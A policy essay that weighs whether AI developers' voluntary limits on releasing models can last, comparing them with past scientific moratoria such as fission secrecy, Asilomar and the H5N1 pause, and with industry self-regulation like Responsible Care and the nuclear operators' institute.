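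Anthropic's Mythos model is a real case that roughly fits. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June 2026 and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, about two to three months after Anthropic began to hold Mythos back. AISI says GPT-5.5 and a preview of Mythos showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had seen. The two models weren't necessarily equal, and OpenAI had its own safeguards, but customers could get a big advance before June.

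The timeline depends on rivals choosing to sell what they can build. They might not, if they fear the same danger or expect customers to object. But Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November 2026, as Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) notes, while Anthropic was putting general releases on hold.

It also assumes that the lag stays constant when the leader slows down. If rivals make progress independently, each delay shrinks the lag. But rivals may learn by copying the leader, for example through distillation, training a model on another model's answers. The White House has accused Chinese companies of doing this improperly. Rivals can't copy answers from a model that only its developer can use.

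Let *c* be the share of a rival's progress that comes from copying the leader's newest models. If the leader withholds its next model, a rival that is *L* months behind needs

*L* / (1 − *c*)

months to match it. With a four-month lag, that is 5.3 months if *c* is one quarter and 8 months if *c* is one half. Nobody outside the companies can easily tell what *c* is, so withholding a model might buy twice as much time as the simple timeline suggests, or hardly any extra.

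For ordinary office work, the lag between closed and open models may already be over. RedMonk, a research firm whose analysis @IT summarises, argues that a model needs to be good enough to be useful, not the best available. It suggests that closed models became good enough around November 2025, and open ones between April and July 2026. If a ministry's casework needs only that level of ability, withholding a more advanced model will not keep people involved in it.

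### What the limits can still achieve

The timeline shows when an ability becomes available, but people don't necessarily use it straight away. Many never change the default settings. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, even experienced users kept some approval prompts in most sessions. Suppose three suppliers serve 80% of a country's office workers, and 60% of those workers keep the default settings. The defaults those suppliers choose would then apply to 48% of the country's office workers, without any new law.

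That estimate is only an illustration, since the study didn't test what would happen under a different default. The firms with the most to gain from autonomy are the most likely to change the default settings. If they grow faster than the rest, as the selection argument implies, the share of work done under the defaults will fall.

Switching to an open model can also be difficult. Business Standard reports that businesses often stay with closed models because somebody has to deploy, manage and govern an open one. Tom's Hardware reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and that the best open model that can run on a single server scored ten points below the best model overall. A ministry that must keep citizens' data on its own machines may therefore lag further behind the best models than one that can rent a model from a hosting company.

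A few months' delay can help people who can act quickly. A software company can use the time to find and repair flaws before attackers have the same tools. Legislatures usually need longer. The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, more than three years after the Commission proposed it in April 2021. Four to eight months might be enough for a legislature to amend a bill already under discussion, or for a ministry to finish a trial before it commits itself. The timing matters especially with open-weight models, because nobody can recall them once people have copies. AISI calls this "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

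Limits can also set norms that last longer than the delay. Amodei points out that the White House Accord advocated steps similar to Anthropic's commitment on embedded evaluators. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that he now wants a law that would let authorities block a dangerous model's release, training or internal use. Such a law could stop an American rival from selling what the leading developer withholds. Greg Casar, a Democratic member of Congress, thinks slowing down isn't enough and has proposed a ban on AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

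Both proposals mainly concern the most capable AI, so neither would stop a ministry from using older models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing closed models so far doesn't cover open ones.

### What employers, governments and voters would have to do

Developers have the most influence over when new abilities go on sale and how agents behave by default. They could also make people less likely to defer to AI advice. For example, a system could show its recommendation only after an official has entered her own view of a claim. But a busy ministry might turn that feature off, and the developer can't make the ministry give officials enough time to think.

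Employers control that time, and they decide whether anyone still knows how to do the work. If the online shop keeps a programmer who understands the payment code, it pays her salary while its competitors save that money. A cautious developer faces a similar disadvantage against its rivals. In a preliminary paper, Dasdan makes a similar argument about working hours, and thinks that even European labour rules only partly overcome the competitive pressure. A ministry has no competitors that can take its customers, so it is freer to keep its clerks if the finance minister will pay for them.

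Governments would have to deal with wages and taxes. Kulveit and colleagues point out that employers must follow rules on pay and safety for human workers and often contribute to their social security, but face few equivalent costs when AI does the same work. A government could tax revenue from AI and use some of the money to keep people in important jobs. It would also need other governments to cooperate. If only some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to preserve people's influence, the most powerful economies could be those where people have the least influence.

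Voters can push for these measures, but they have most influence while the government still depends on their work and taxes.

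## When have scientists limited their own work, and did it last?

Scientists have several times agreed to stop work they considered dangerous, or to keep it secret, although no law required them to. Like AI developers, they knew that if they held back, a competitor might do the work first. But most of them gave up a publication or some months of research, not a company's main source of income.

Five features are useful for comparing these cases:

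- Number of actors: how many groups have to hold back for the limit to work.
- Gain forgone: what each of them gives up in money, fame or knowledge.
- Visibility of a breach: how likely others are to notice if somebody carries on.
- Outside enforcement: whether anyone other than the participants can block or punish a breach.
- End condition: whether the limit lapses on a stated date or after a stated event.

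People may accept a six-month limit on their work that they would refuse if it were indefinite, but once it lapses, the protection ends unless something else has replaced the limit.

### Nuclear fission, 1939–40

The physicist Leo Szilard worried about nuclear weapons before anybody knew how to build one. In 1935 he suggested that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. After the discovery in late 1938 that uranium atoms could split, he wanted to keep secret whether a splitting atom released enough neutrons to split others in a chain reaction. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered Szilard's plea for secrecy with "Nuts!" Fermi thought a chain reaction unlikely.

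On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose group in Paris was working on the same question. In *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalls telling Joliot that nobody should publish if fission turned out to release neutrons. Weart describes a more tentative letter, in which Szilard wrote that some restriction might be necessary and that he would cable if his colleagues agreed on one. Weeks went by without a cable, and in March the French group published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

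Szilard kept trying because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons, the figure that mattered for a bomb. Fermi disliked secrecy but accepted a majority decision, and the Columbia group asked the journal *Physical Review* to hold its papers. Two leading British physicists promised their support, a rival group in Washington agreed to withhold future results, and Niels Bohr agreed despite his doubts. At the end of March, Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris to ask Joliot to join them.

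Joliot refused within about a week. Weart gives several reasons. Joliot believed in open science, and he needed to publish first to raise money for work on nuclear power. He also doubted that everybody would keep an unprecedented pact which, as far as he knew, came from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. He had also seen a press release that wrongly credited an American group with already publishing his result. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, attributes the refusal to a letter in *Physical Review* that was sent in before all the Americans had joined the agreement. In both accounts, Joliot had reason to think that others weren't holding back. An agreement between two AI developers can end in the same way if one mistakenly believes that the other isn't holding back.

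On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, which began to support research on nuclear energy.

A second attempt to withhold sensitive fission research succeeded a year later. In June 1940, *Physical Review* printed a letter describing the first step towards making plutonium, and physicists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who chaired a committee on uranium publications, wrote to journal editors on his own initiative, asking them to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee would circulate the sensitive ones privately and eventually publish them with their original dates, so the authors kept the credit. Weart dates the proposal to around the start of June and Smyth to April, but they agree that it came from scientists. Within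 a few weeks American journals had stopped printing sensitive work on fission, without government involvement.

Secrecy may have mattered a great deal. Fermi had found that carbon absorbs few enough neutrons to be used in a reactor, and Columbia persuaded him not to publish. German physicists wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many and relied on deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, which was always in short supply. Weart thinks publication could conceivably have changed the course of the war, though nobody can know. Secrecy also drew attention to the research. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on fission had vanished from foreign journals, and he wrote to Stalin to urge work on a bomb.

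Many of the same people took part in both attempts. In 1940 Breit needed only a few editors to agree, rather than every laboratory, and he offered authors a way to keep credit for being first. But France was also collapsing, and Ernest Lawrence, who headed a leading Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. The better design coincided with the war, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

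### Recombinant DNA, 1974–76

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join genes from different organisms. An article on the Nobel Prize website traces concern about this work to a molecule that combined the DNA of a monkey virus with genes from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Paul Berg of Stanford met a small group of scientists in April 1974, and on 26 July *Science* published their open letter proposing a moratorium until an international conference could assess the dangers. According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, the moratorium covered experiments with animal tumour viruses and those that could make bacteria more toxic or resistant to drugs.

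Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* says that everyone observed the moratorium. Nobody inspected laboratories, so we know only that no breach came to light. The moratorium lasted seven months, until about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed on principles for resuming the work, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder of medical research, turned many of these principles into rules in June 1976. NIH relaxed the rules over the following years as laboratories gained experience and the feared dangers failed to appear, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015).

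Scholars disagree about what Asilomar shows. In *Self-Regulation of Science* (2016), Baskin, Gatter and colleagues take the history of the first NIH guidelines as evidence that scientists can regulate themselves. A more critical essay, carried by the Center for Genetics and Society, calls the meeting's reputation "near-mythic" and suggests that self-governance may get the public to acquiesce while leaving authority with scientists.

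Another possible explanation for compliance is the power of funders. A biologist who depended on NIH grants had good reason to follow NIH's rules, whatever she thought of Berg's letter. No such rules existed from July 1974 to February 1975, so researchers probably complied then mainly because of self-restraint and the opinion of colleagues, though they could guess which side their funders would take. After June 1976, once the NIH rules were in place, compliance is much weaker evidence of self-restraint. Private companies would be a better test for that period, because the rules didn't bind them.

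Scientists also had reason to fear stricter rules from elsewhere. On the day NIH issued its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, debated a ban on all recombinant DNA research, which would have covered Harvard and MIT. The moratorium also did not require anyone to give up the commercial prospects. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, while the moratorium was in force.

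### Transmissible bird flu, 2012–13

News emerged in 2011 that two groups, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread more easily among mammals. In January 2012 leading flu researchers agreed to pause such work. KFF's *Voluntary Moratorium On H5N1 Research Ends; Fate Of U.S.-Funded Research Unknown* reports that they first set the pause at 60 days, to give funders and health authorities time to create safeguards.

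The pause lasted a year. Forty scientists ended it with a letter on 23 January 2013, according to CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013). They wrote that the pause's aims "have been met in some countries and are close to being met in others", as quoted in MDedge's *H5N1 flu researchers lift self-imposed moratorium*. But scientists were not to restart in countries that hadn't yet decided on conditions for the work, and the United States was still deciding how to handle research it funded, according to Breindl's *Post-Discussion, Scientists End Voluntary Avian Flu Moratorium* (2013).

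So the participants extended this pause under pressure, which a simple racing model wouldn't predict. But it held back the two leading groups less than it seems, since they already had their main results and published them in 2012. The participants also depended on funders who were watching closely. Francis Collins and Anthony Fauci, who ran NIH and its infectious disease institute, publicly applauded the pause and said it had provided time for thoughtful consideration.

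Governments have since restricted this research much more than the scientists did. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* describes a series of US policies on it after the pause. The latest, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), bars federal funding for work that makes a pathogen more transmissible or changes which species it can infect, if this could seriously harm society. Researchers who fail to report such work can lose their grants and become ineligible for new ones for up to five years. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), Wain-Hobson, a critic of this research, reads the policy as prohibiting experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. However, the government encourages but does not require institutions that take no federal money to adopt equivalent oversight.

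The policy also shows how hard such a rule is to write. Earlier rules relied on a limited list of pathogens, while this one depends on the possible consequences of the research (Cobb, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, 2026). The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, fears that in practice the new policy could be too lax or too strict (Huxiu, *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议*, 2026). About half of the 40 projects the government suspended in 2025 concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

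### Editing human embryos, 2015–18

By 2015 the gene-editing tool CRISPR had made it plausible to change an embryo's DNA in a way that its descendants would inherit. That March a group of scientists including Berg strongly discouraged anyone from trying this in patients. In December the organisers of an international summit in Washington said it would be irresponsible to proceed until researchers had resolved safety questions and there was broad agreement in society.

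In November 2018, the Shenzhen researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. A few scientists abroad had known of his plans, and some had advised him against them, but nobody alerted the public. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in December 2019, and China later made implanting edited embryos a crime.

The limit was weak in almost every respect. Many fertility clinics and laboratories could obtain the tools, and whoever went first could expect to become famous. He Jiankui's work stayed secret until shortly before he announced it. The limit was supposed to hold until society agreed to lift it, but nobody had said how to establish that agreement. In 2017 the US National Academies said that clinical trials might be permissible under strict conditions, which researchers who wanted to go ahead quickly could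 cite in their favor.

The norm may still have had some effect despite this breach. Most scientists condemned He Jiankui, and other researchers didn't rush to copy him. But the 2015 statements could have protected the twins only if everyone able to edit embryos had followed them.

### Mirror-image bacteria, since 2024

Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and life on Earth mostly uses one of the two. A mirror bacterium would consist of the opposite forms. It could be dangerous because immune systems, which recognise molecules largely by shape, might not detect it. In December 2024 a group of scientists argued in *Science* that nobody should build one, and published a 299-page technical report with the evidence. Several of them had once considered mirror organisms a long-term goal, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating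 it*.

Some of the scientists who warned against mirror life wrote in Think Global Health that nobody should create it "unless future research convincingly demonstrates that it would not pose severe risks". They added that self-restraint by scientists would not be enough.

Scientists seem to lose little by giving up mirror bacteria. NTI's *Risky Business* argues that a living mirror organism has no practical benefit, whereas individual mirror molecules might lead to more stable drugs. BBC Science Focus reports that no research group is known to be trying to build such an organism, although the EU, the US and China funded related projects as recently as 2019.

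Scientists disagree more about limiting earlier research than about banning whole mirror organisms. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror-image molecules, says that mirror organisms are far beyond present science. He and others consider a broad moratorium on early-stage work premature, according to *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*. A ban could start earlier, at the mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the structure that builds a cell's proteins. WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) says that some scientists would forbid making one. By the time somebody could break a ban on whole organisms, most of the difficult work would be finished.

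Funders and governments have begun to act on the call. ECOticias reports that two private funders, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, won't pay for work aimed at creating mirror organisms. A footnote in the US policy of July 2026 bars federal funding for such work. GCBR Organization Updates (2026) reports that an American and a Chinese arms-control organisation jointly said such organisms should never exist. But Huxiu noted in September that no government had passed a law banning the research.

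In November, *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein et al., 2026) estimated that scientists might be able to create mirror life in 10 to 30 years. The limit on creating it is holding, but nobody is able to break it yet.

### Scoring the cases

In the table, 2 means a feature favoured the limit, 1 means it was mixed, and 0 means it worked against the limit. Fission has two rows because the two attempts differed so much.

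| Case | Few actors | Small gain forgone | Visible breach | Outside enforcement | Clear end | Total | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 | Collapsed within weeks |
| Fission, 1940 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 7 | Held into the war |
| Recombinant DNA | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 | Held until rules replaced it |
| Bird flu | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 7 | Held for a year |
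| Embryo editing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | One researcher broke it |
| Mirror bacteria | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 | Holding, but untested |

The limits with higher totals did better, but this is weak evidence because anyone scoring the cases already knows how they ended. Several scores are also debatable. For example, the recombinant DNA moratorium would get 0 for outside enforcement if we counted only the months before the NIH rules. We also weighted the factors equally for convenience, but a limit on embryo editing that scored 2 on everything except the number of actors might still fail, since one person was enough to break it.

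### Famous cases and forgotten ones

These cases are not a random sample. Historians write about some limits and not others, and nobody knows whether they favor the ones that lasted or the ones that failed. Suppose scientists have tried 100 limits, of which 30 lasted. If historians wrote about 15 of the successes and 10 of the failures, 60% of the recorded limits would have lasted. If they wrote about 3 successes and 35 failures, the figure would be about 8%.

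The legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that people underestimate restraint because they remember the dangerous weapons that were built better than those that weren't. His examples include radiological "death dust", weather warfare, nuclear-powered aircraft and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states started or considered. In England, mechanised sawmills went undeveloped for centuries because people wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

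However, many of these projects ended because of cost, political infighting or doubts that they would work. They show that technologies that once seemed inevitable may never arrive, but they don't show people giving up something they wanted. Secret breaches create the opposite bias by making failed limits look successful. The Soviet Union, for instance, kept developing biological weapons in secret after signing a treaty that banned them.

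The research group AI Impacts looks for cases in which people held back from a technology despite a strong incentive to pursue it. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three that it has investigated: geoengineering, nuclear power and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test vaccines. The group estimates that cooling the planet artificially could be worth $1–10 trillion a year and cost $1–10 billion, yet climate scientists and campaigners have blocked even small experiments.

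AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* concludes that social norms, especially when backed by enforceable rules, can restrain very valuable technologies. Regulators and ethics boards are cautious partly because people blame them for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something useful. Norms can depend on a few prominent people. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research, the number of papers on it rose more than twentyfold in two years.

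AI Impacts is most doubtful about whether those who held back were tempted. An earlier Covid vaccine would have saved many lives, but Pfizer might not have earned much more from it. A company doesn't need much self-restraint to forgo benefits that go mostly to the public.

### What carries over to AI companies

On the same scale, Anthropic's 14-day waiting period would score 2 for the small number of frontier developers, 2 for its clear end, and 0 each for visibility and outside enforcement. It would at first score 1 for the gain given up by waiting, for a total of 5. As new models take less time to build, a 14-day wait means giving up more, so the total could fall to 4, the same as fission secrecy in 1939. A limit on release would score higher on visibility.

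Anthropic has already applied graded containment to AI by modelling its AI Safety Levels on the biosafety levels that laboratories use. But NIH relaxed its rules when experience suggested that the danger was small, whereas Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause when it could no longer show that the risk was low.

Temporary limits also seem able to give others time to act, if they are ready to use it. NIH issued its rules less than two years after Berg's letter. The flu researchers waited for governments to decide, and some did. Likewise, while an AI developer pauses, someone needs to prepare what will follow the pause.

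Past cases of scientific restraint differ most from AI in how much developers would give up by holding back. Maas points out that restraint was easier when a technology needed long development, had an uncertain payoff and earned nothing along the way. AI earns money at every stage. Industry self-regulation is a closer comparison here because those companies also give up revenue. AI Impacts adds that the geoengineering taboo took hold while the field was tiny, whereas thousands of people have already built careers in AI.

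Keeping a technology off the market can also slow its development. Nuclear power stayed expensive partly because few new plants meant few chances to learn how to build them cheaply. This effect is probably weaker for AI, because developers can keep learning from models they use only internally. AI development is also harder to observe than the construction of a nuclear plant, because a data centre training a new model may look just like one updating a search engine.

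Scientists also had an easier task because they were forbidding acts that either happen or don't, such as publishing a paper on fission or implanting an edited embryo. If a ministry hands over its casework to AI a little at a time, there is no single day on which it clearly breaks a limit. However, a gradual loss of control wouldn't result from one person's decision, as embryo editing did. If nine out of ten suppliers keep a limit on autonomy and the tenth breaks it, people may still make most of the decisions, at least until customers move to the tenth.

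## When have industries policed themselves, and what did it achieve?

Chemical companies, nuclear operators and banks have all promised to restrain themselves at their own expense, which makes them a closer match for AI developers than scientists who gave up a few months of research. Economists have measured some of the results. Companies that signed up to voluntary rules often did little better than companies that didn't, and sometimes did worse. The scheme with the best reputation had the support of inspectors, insurers and a government regulator.

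### The chemical industry's promise

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole chemical industry's reputation. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, according to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). Jennifer Nash, who studies industry codes, notes that trade associations have imposed such codes only where citizens and governments thought an industry was unsafe or couldn't control itself.

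The main American chemical trade association launched Responsible Care in October 1989 and required all its members to take part. The association said it wanted to improve members' environmental and safety performance, and through that the public's opinion of them. King and Lenox write that it was also strongly committed to protecting the industry from outside intervention. Members agreed to follow more than 100 management practices on matters such as pollution, worker safety and emergency planning.

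The codes listed areas for companies to work on but set no targets for how much to achieve. A company could meet the requirement for "ongoing reduction of wastes" by redesigning its production process or by using less paper in its offices. Each year it graded its own progress, and its chief executive signed the result. No outsider had to check. One of the association's board members called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and when King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

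King and Lenox tracked the toxic emissions that 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 firms, reported under US law from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of its size in the same line of business. Firms that joined Responsible Care already polluted more than their peers, and they improved more slowly after joining. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant once the analysis allowed for lasting differences between firms. King and Lenox therefore found no sign that membership helped, and only weak evidence that it did harm.

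The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. A member of Responsible Care could therefore report large cuts while doing no better than companies that had promised nothing. After 1990, non-members improved faster than they had before, but members did not. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it. If so, Responsible Care raised standards at companies outside it, as Amodei hopes Anthropic's example will, but did not raise its own members' standards.

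The industry defended its programme in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) by citing recognition at a United Nations summit in Johannesburg and a new management system that had replaced the old codes. Neither shows whether members had cut their emissions faster.

### The problem of who joins

Companies choose whether to join a voluntary programme, so members and non-members may differ before it has any effect. Suppose the companies that join have old plants. On their own they would cut emissions by 2% a year, and the programme raises that to 3%. Companies with modern plants stay out and cut theirs by 5%. Members' annual cuts would be two percentage points smaller than non-members', even though the programme had increased them. Comparing the two groups can also overstate the programme's effect, if companies that are already cutting emissions join to get credit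 for it.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, addressed this problem with data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They used an instrumental variable, which is something that affects whether a company joins the programme but doesn't otherwise affect pollution at the plant being studied. For example, political pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might make Dow more likely to join Responsible Care, but it wouldn't directly make Dow clean up a plant in Louisiana. If the Louisiana plant's pollution still changes when Dow joins for this reason, the programme is the likely cause.

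By this method, belonging to Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average. Pollution fell by about 4% a year across the whole sample, so the increase would offset three to four years of that decline. The method assumes that Dow's engineers in New Jersey don't share what they learn with their colleagues in Louisiana. If they do, part of the effect could come from the pressure in New Jersey rather than from the programme.

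The size of the effect also depends on the sample and the measure. In an earlier version of their paper, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used fewer plants and found no average reduction in pollution per employee. Several versions of that analysis found an increase of 7–9% in toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee. They also warned that King and Lenox had relied on a noisy measure of output. A plant whose production fell by 20% was supposed to report 0.8, but some might have written 8 or 80. Still, none of the three analyses found that the average member cut its pollution faster.

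### Fewer accidents, but not less pollution

The same two economists reached the opposite conclusion about accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) covers 2,963 plants over the same years. It counts work-related accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital, according to their slides on the research. They found that Responsible Care reduced these accidents by 2.99 a year for every 100 plants, or 69.3%.

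That estimate implies about 4.3 accidents per 100 plants without the programme. When Finger and Gamper-Rabindran matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, the reduction was only 0.66 per 100, or about 15% of that baseline. The larger estimate assumes that pressure over pollution affects accidents only by making companies join. Managers under scrutiny for pollution might well tighten their safety procedures too, so the true figure could be closer to the smaller one.

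One likely reason for the contrast is that an explosion wrecks the company's own equipment, kills its employees and attracts reporters, while a steady release of a toxic chemical mostly harms the neighbours, who may never connect it with their illnesses. King and Lenox make the related point that fishermen who agree to limit their catch are protecting the fish they depend on, whereas the chemical companies were protecting their reputation, which a trade association can improve without reducing pollution.

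For an AI developer, a deleted customer database is like an explosion, while a ministry slowly losing the staff who could do its casework is more like pollution. Self-regulation could therefore make agents much more reliable without slowing a gradual loss of control.

### What outside certification added

Responsible Care made certification by outside auditors compulsory from 2005, which is roughly what critics had asked for. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with non-members before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found that certification had no statistically detectable effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made a similar comparison with 1,136 plants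 and found no significant effect on accidents.

These results don't prove that certification had no effect, and they concern only what the auditors added, not the whole programme. Auditors may have changed little because of what they were checking. If a code requires a plan to reduce pollution, an auditor can confirm that the plan exists and that somebody is responsible for it without checking whether pollution fell. The White House Accord of 2026 has the same weakness. Its auditors check whether a company's controls work, but the accord doesn't limit how much the company may automate.

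Certification seems to have worked better in environmental management than in other cases. ISO 14001 is an international standard for managing an organisation's effects on the environment, and companies can have an outsider verify that they meet it. *Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets*, a study of thousands of American factories, found that the standard attracted companies that were already cleaner, and that these companies improved further after adopting it. But the gains may be small. In *Motivating Without Mandates*, Coglianese and Nash (2016) describe another careful study, in which certified plants were out of compliance with the law for only about a week less than other plants.

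In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King is more optimistic about Responsible Care, citing a government report that credited his research with helping the programme achieve its promise. The studies of certification don't support this. The trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, says its members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017, but it gives no figure for companies outside the programme. Members' emissions can fall a long way for reasons other than the programme, as they did in the 1990s.

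### Voluntary environmental programmes in general

Responsible Care could be unrepresentative of voluntary programmes. *Assessing the Performance of Voluntary Environmental Programs* (Darnall and Sides, 2008), a meta-analysis of earlier American studies covering many programmes, found that participants as a group improved their environmental performance no more than non-participants did.

A much larger meta-analysis, *When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective?* (Flankova, Tashman and colleagues, 2024), suggests that an average can hide differences between good and bad designs. It pooled 103 studies of 23 programmes and found that programmes with more rigorous internal rules did more for their participants' environmental and financial performance. That is encouraging for anyone designing a voluntary limit. But rigorous programmes may also attract better companies, and pooling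 studies doesn't correct for this if the original studies didn't.

A set of case studies summarised in the magazine Resources (2007) found effects of between zero and 28%, or between zero and 10% for energy programmes. The US Environmental Protection Agency's 33/50 programme shows how hard these effects are to measure. It asked companies to cut their releases of 17 chemicals by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. Coglianese and Nash describe one study that credited the programme with a 28% reduction in its first three years, and another that found most of the reductions had happened before it began. A third study, of the chemical industry, found that the benefit disappeared when it excluded two ozone-depleting chemicals that companies had to phase out under binding rules.

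Even a programme that works may not achieve much if few companies join. If companies responsible for a fifth of an industry's emissions take part and cut theirs by 10% more than they otherwise would, the industry's emissions end up only 2% lower. Coglianese and Nash describe a "participation paradox", in which the programmes with the greatest rewards also set the strictest entry requirements and so attract the fewest members. The agency's flagship programme had about 575 members at its peak, out of hundreds of thousands of facilities that could have applied. Frontier AI differs in this respect because a handful of developers make up most of the field.

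Members can also choose what to report. Participants in a US government register of greenhouse gas reductions reported selectively, which let them report reductions while increasing their emissions. An AI developer could similarly publish results for its most thoroughly tested models and say little about the agents its own staff use.

Coglianese and Nash conclude that voluntary programmes work best when a government can verify companies' claims and mandatory rules seem likely if the programme fails. Before the US Environmental Protection Agency launched 33/50, a voluntary programme to reduce toxic chemical releases, it had announced that it would regulate most of the chemicals covered. Even then, Coglianese and Nash generally find small effects and see voluntary programmes as at most a modest supplement to regulation.

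### The nuclear operators' institute

The US nuclear industry offers the strongest case for self-regulation. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and by the end of that year the companies that ran the country's reactors had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). They feared that another accident at any plant could close every plant. The political scientist Joseph Rees named his 1994 book, *Hostages of Each Other*, after this shared risk.

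The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends teams of experienced operators, including staff from other companies' plants, to inspect each plant roughly every two years. It grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5. The public doesn't see the grades, but at an annual meeting chief executives learn how their plants compare with everyone else's. The secrecy makes it easier for plant staff to talk openly about mistakes, and the meeting makes a bad grade embarrassing for the chief executive, who can pay to fix the problem.

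Nuclear operators face financial pressure as well as embarrassment. Jack Devanney, who writes about nuclear power, points out that American law makes operators share the cost of a serious accident, so they effectively insure each other. He says a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. Devanney, whose blog is openly hostile to the official regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), credits INPO's inspectors with knowing where the real problems were.

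But INPO also relied on the NRC. King and Lenox report that the institute twice chose to share its assessment of a plant with the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The two bodies also pressed the same companies. The NRC closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the plant's owner a scathing report, and the company's president resigned soon afterwards.

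Rees drew on well over a hundred interviews to describe how poor safety practices were before the accident and how much they changed. Performance data also show improvement. American reactors produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980, 66% in 1990 and 88% in 2000. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from several per reactor each year in the early 1980s to less than one by the late 1990s. It is hard for badly run plants to combine high output with few emergency shutdowns. High output alone would be weaker evidence of safety, since a reckless owner could skip maintenance to keep a reactor running.

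It's much harder to say how much of this was due to INPO. Every operator joined at about the same time, so there are no non-members to compare them with. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger gave this as a reason for studying the chemical industry instead. The NRC also imposed many new requirements after the accident. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* credits the protest movements with whatever safety culture the industry had, because their members learned enough engineering and law to challenge individual plants.

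The timing suggests that INPO deserves some, but not all, of the credit for the rise in reactor output. Output rose 32 points between 1980 and 2000, but only ten of those points came in the institute's first decade. Electricity markets opened to competition in the 1990s, which gave owners a new reason to keep reactors running. Davis and Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, found that market reform and the sale of reactors to larger operators raised the reactors' output by about 10%. Most of those sales happened at the very end of the 1990s or later, so they explain little of the earlier improvement, though owners may have prepared for competition in advance.

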